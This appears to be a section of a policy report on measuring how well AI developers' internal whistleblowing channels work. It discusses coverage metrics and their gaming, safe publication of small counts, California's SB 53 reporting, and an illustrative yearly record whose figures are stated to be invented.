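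Another measure is whether reporters would recommend the channel to a colleague who witnessed wrongdoing. A yes is ambiguous, since a kind reply can satisfy someone whose warning was ignored. The answers are more informative if the company separates people whose reports led to a correction from people whose reports it rejected. If people whose reports were rejected would still recommend the channel, they probably thought the investigation was fair. A company can bias the results by surveying only people who stayed, or by paying unhappy reporters to leave quietly.

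The share of anonymous reports is harder to interpret. Nowers and Terracol say a falling share may mean that trust is growing. But the share could also fall because frightened employees have stopped reporting. If a channel gets 20 named and 20 anonymous reports one year, and 20 named and 5 anonymous the next, the anonymous share falls from 50% to 20% even though no more people gave their names.

### When a measure becomes a target

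People rewarded for improving a figure may do so in ways that don't serve its purpose. Coverage is open to this problem, known as Goodhart's law. Suppose outside audits found 12 of the 20 problems, and the channel held none of those 12. If the company cancels the audits, only the other 8 problems come to light. Coverage then rises from 30% (6 of 20) to 75% (6 of 8), although the channel has caught no more problems than before.

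A narrower definition of harm can also lower the share of missed events without any additional reports. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events, or about 60, to be harm. If the inspectors had agreed and removed those events from the count, the share missed would have fallen from 49% to about 34%.

An employee could also file a vague warning at the start of every project, so that every later problem would count as already reported. Publishing coverage together with the share of reports that lead to an inspection helps, because hundreds of empty warnings would lower that share. An outsider should define what counts as a serious problem and decide how many audits to run. A determined company will still find gaps, so the outsider should change some of the tests each year.

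### Publishing results when only a few developers exist

AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so publication is possible. But publishing is riskier in a small industry. If a developer announces a single report about biological weapons tests, its managers may quickly guess who wrote it.

Nowers and Terracol recommend replacing small numbers with ranges, such as "1-3", and giving exact figures only above that. They keep "none" as a separate category. This also means that if a developer publishes "none" for a year when an engineer filed a report, she knows the developer didn't count it.

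Publishing a range doesn't hide the exact number of reports if readers can work it out from other figures. Suppose five developers publish how many reports they received. One received 4, three received none, and the fifth gives only the range "1-3". If a regulator then publishes an exact total of 6, anyone can work out that the fifth received 2. To prevent this, the regulator would have to give a range as well.

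Figures on rare events are safer to publish when they combine several developers or several years. Coverage needs particular care, because managers who had a list of known incidents and saw a figure of "1 of 2" would learn that someone had reported one of them. Test results can be published exactly, because no real employee wrote the test reports. An independent auditor with access to the files could also state publicly, for example, that an engineer had examined every serious report within two weeks. AIWI favours a recurring external audit, though outsiders would have to trust the auditor.

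The AI industry's first large trial of this will be in California. The Attorney General's first yearly summary of insider reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include outcomes. It also exempts the original reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them and check the summary. The Attorney General could still choose to include how many reports led to an inquiry or a correction, perhaps as a range.

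### A yearly record for an AI channel

The record below is for the internal reporting channel of an imaginary large developer, and all its figures are invented. A developer would give the full version to its directors and a regulator, and publish a version that gives ranges instead of exact figures or combines several years.

| Entry | Figure | Required by EU rules? | Required by SB 53? | Proposed by |
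|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 48, of which 15 serious if true | Company must record each one, but needn't publish a count | Directors see covered reports quarterly | Nowers and Terracol; AIWI |
| Acknowledged within seven days | 47 of 48 | Acknowledgement yes, figure no | No | Nowers and Terracol |
| Serious reports leading to an information request, a technical check, a changed decision | 14, 9 and 4 of 15 | Reporter must get feedback, but no figure | Reporter and directors learn of actions taken, but no figure | New, building on Nowers and Terracol |
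| Minor reports leading to a technical check | 10 of 33 | No | No | New |
| Serious reports closed | 4 corrected, 4 unfounded, 2 too vague, 1 outside remit; 4 still open | No | No | Nowers and Terracol |
| Coverage over three years | 6 of 20 | No | No | New |
| Covered problems acted on before exposure | 2 of 6 | No | No | New |
| Median lead time | 120 days | No | No | New |
| Test reports reaching an engineer in two weeks | 30 of 30 | No | No | New |
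| Named reporters who left within a year | 5 of 20, against 12% of colleagues | Bans retaliation, but no figure | Bans retaliation, but no figure | AIWI; comparison new |
| Reporters who would use the channel again | 11 of 16 | No | No | Adapted from Nowers and Terracol |

The EU column leaves out the Article 27(2) statistics on external reports because it covers only duties on companies. The SB 53 entries cover only reports from employees who work on safety risks, so the developer's directors might legally see far fewer than 48 reports.

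The prompt acknowledgements and the 14 information requests are consistent with a channel that warns of danger and with one that only reassures. The technical checks are better evidence that the channel warns of danger. Engineers checked 60% of serious reports but only 30% of minor ones, and the developer changed four decisions, which it would have had little reason to do for show. The perfect test results also support this view, although they are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

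The channel had no report of 14 of the 20 serious problems that came out by another route. The other 6 were reported, typically four months early, but nobody acted in time on 4 of them. The 4 in 6 figure probably makes the channel look worse than it is, because problems the developer corrected quickly were less likely to come out by another route and be counted. The departures are a reason for concern but could be due to chance.

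The most likely explanation is that the developer handles many of the reports it receives reasonably well but never receives most of the important ones. It should next ask staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they knew about the 14 missing problems. If several people did, the developer needs to find out why they kept quiet. If nobody did, a better hotline wouldn't have helped, and the developer needs to monitor its models better.
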